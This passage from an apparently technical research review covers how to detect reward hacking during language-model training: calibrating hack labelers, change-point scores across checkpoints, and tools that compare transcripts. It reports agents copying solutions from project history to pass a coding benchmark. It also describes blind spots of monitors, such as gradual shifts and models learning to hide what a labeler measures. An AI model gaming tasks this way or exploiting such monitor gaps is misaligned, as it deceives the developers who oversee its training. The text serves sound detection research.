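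A difference this large would distort a hacking weight. Suppose a labeler catches 90% of hacks on short tasks but 64% in agent transcripts, and wrongly flags 5% of clean responses on both. If 20% of the agent transcripts contain hacks, the labeler flags 16.8% of them. Correcting with the error rates from the short tasks gives an estimate of 14%. If training moved gradually from short tasks to agent tasks, the estimated hacking rate would fall from 20% to 14% even if the model kept hacking at the same rate.

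The fix is to use a separate calibration set for each source of tasks. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to build confidence intervals for the share of each class from a table of the labeler's errors. Their precision depends on the class with the fewest labeled examples, so a calibration set with thousands of clean transcripts and five hacks would still give a wide interval.

Some developers may prefer the labeler's probabilities to its yes-or-no answers because the probabilities contain more information. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, using them cut the mean squared error by a factor of 2 to 10, depending on how much the mix of classes had changed. But this works reliably only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the responses given a 30% chance of being hacks are hacks. In one of their examples, the error from poor calibration grew as the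 true mix moved away from the one used to train the labeler. A labeler trained before hacking spread could therefore become less accurate as hacking became more common.

Training a labeler on more examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. It got better at ranking hacks above clean responses on five of the six, but on the other its area under the curve fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

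Removing the model's reasoning from the transcripts raised the small Qwen labeler's area under the curve from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered that of a larger one, Qwen 3.5 Flash, from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set of examples. A developer who changes the transcript format during a run therefore needs to recalibrate the labeler. Using the labeler's flags as a penalty during training also risks teaching the model to hide what the labeler measures.

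### Detecting change without a list of strategies

Any list of candidate strategies may be incomplete, so it helps to have a test that doesn't use one. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that physicists use to find abrupt changes such as water boiling. The method compares a model's responses before and after each point in training to find where they differ most.

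For each point, the researchers take the L checkpoints before it and the L checkpoints after it and average the response probabilities on each side. They then calculate a dissimilarity score, which for one prompt works out to

D = ½ · Σ_y [ P_before(y) − P_after(y) ]² / [ P_before(y) + P_after(y) ]

The score is 0 if the two sides give identical responses and 1 if every response can be traced to one side. A peak in the score marks a possible change in behavior. Listing every response is impossible, so the researchers sample some and calculate each one's probability at the checkpoints on both sides.

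The first test of the method had a known answer. The prompt asked whether a number was larger than 42, and the number varied instead of the checkpoint. For an instruction-tuned Mistral model, the score peaked clearly around 42. But when the prompt was just a number, several Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer handles larger numbers differently. The method can detect that something changed, but a person still has to work out what changed and whether it matters.

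The researchers then applied the method to Pythia, a family of models with released checkpoints from every 1,000 training steps. When they compared the six checkpoints before each point in training with the six after it, the responses changed most at the start of training and again around step 80,000. One layer's weights also changed quickly around that time.

With only one checkpoint on each side, short prompts gave peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each peak came from a single unusual checkpoint, after which the model returned almost to its earlier behavior. Averaging over more checkpoints made these outliers less visible, but it would delay a live warning. The timing of some peaks also depended on the prompt, so a few general prompts could miss a change that affected only coding tasks.

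The score depends on the squared difference, so gradual changes are hard to detect. If hacking jumps from 2% to 30% of responses between two checkpoints, and each response counts only as a hack or not, the score is 0.15. If it rises from 2% to 4%, the score is 0.003. A strategy that spread slowly might never produce a visible peak. Comparing each checkpoint with the start of training would help, because small changes would add up.

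Long responses also cause problems, as they do for a mixture fit. Arnold and colleagues used only ten tokens per response. Over 500 tokens, an average style difference of 0.01 nats per token between neighboring checkpoints adds up to 5 nats, enough to identify the correct side with odds of about 150 to 1. The score would then be close to 1 throughout training, with no clear peaks. Applying the method to decisions instead of full text should avoid this.

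The method would be most useful alongside a mixture fit. If the mixture weights change when the score peaks, the listed strategies may explain the change. If the weights stay the same, the model is probably doing something that isn't on the list.

Changes inside the model aren't a reliable substitute. Rao and colleagues tracked sudden turns in the direction of the weight updates, which earlier work had linked to the start of emergent misalignment. They found such a turn at step 200 of the first round of risky advice but not in the later rounds, and the turns didn't consistently match changes in behavior.

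### Identifying the new strategy

Once a developer knows that something has changed, comparing two groups of responses can reveal what changed. This can work better than asking a language model to look for anything suspicious. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case in which a coding agent had found the correct solution by searching the project's history. Opus described the search as routine until the researchers told it about the exploit.

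Hodoscope summarizes each action an agent takes, groups similar actions and highlights those that are much more common in one set of transcripts than in another. A person then decides whether those actions are a problem. Its creators compared models on a coding benchmark called Commit0 and found that some agents were copying solutions from the project history in the same way, which nobody had reported for that benchmark. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. A developer could use the tool to compare early and late checkpoints, though it would miss a hack that was equally common in both.

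*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process. One language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from two versions of a model and describes how they differ. Another uses that description to judge which version wrote each response to prompts that the first language model never saw. The researchers keep the description only if it helps distinguish the versions.

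The method was tested by secretly instructing one version to adopt a persona, using 36 personas and four runs for each. In every run, at least one description from prompts about other traits identified the persona. This is only weak evidence that the method could catch a new strategy early, because a persona that affects nearly every response is much easier to find than a hack that appears in 1% of them.

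Testing on new responses is essential because searches like these produce many false leads. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the patterns reported by language models were wrong, and found false discovery rates between 40% and 95% for several common search methods.

The researchers lowered this to around 10% by using half of the responses to propose patterns and the other half to test them, with stricter requirements when testing more patterns. This also reduced the number of real patterns found by 36% on average. Their own method, DISCO, found more real patterns with the same guarantee, partly by basing the requirements on the number of patterns it tested instead of a maximum set in advance.

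If a pattern passes such a test, the developer can add it as a candidate strategy and refit the saved rollouts from earlier checkpoints to see when it first appeared. This works only if the prompts gave the model a chance to use the strategy.
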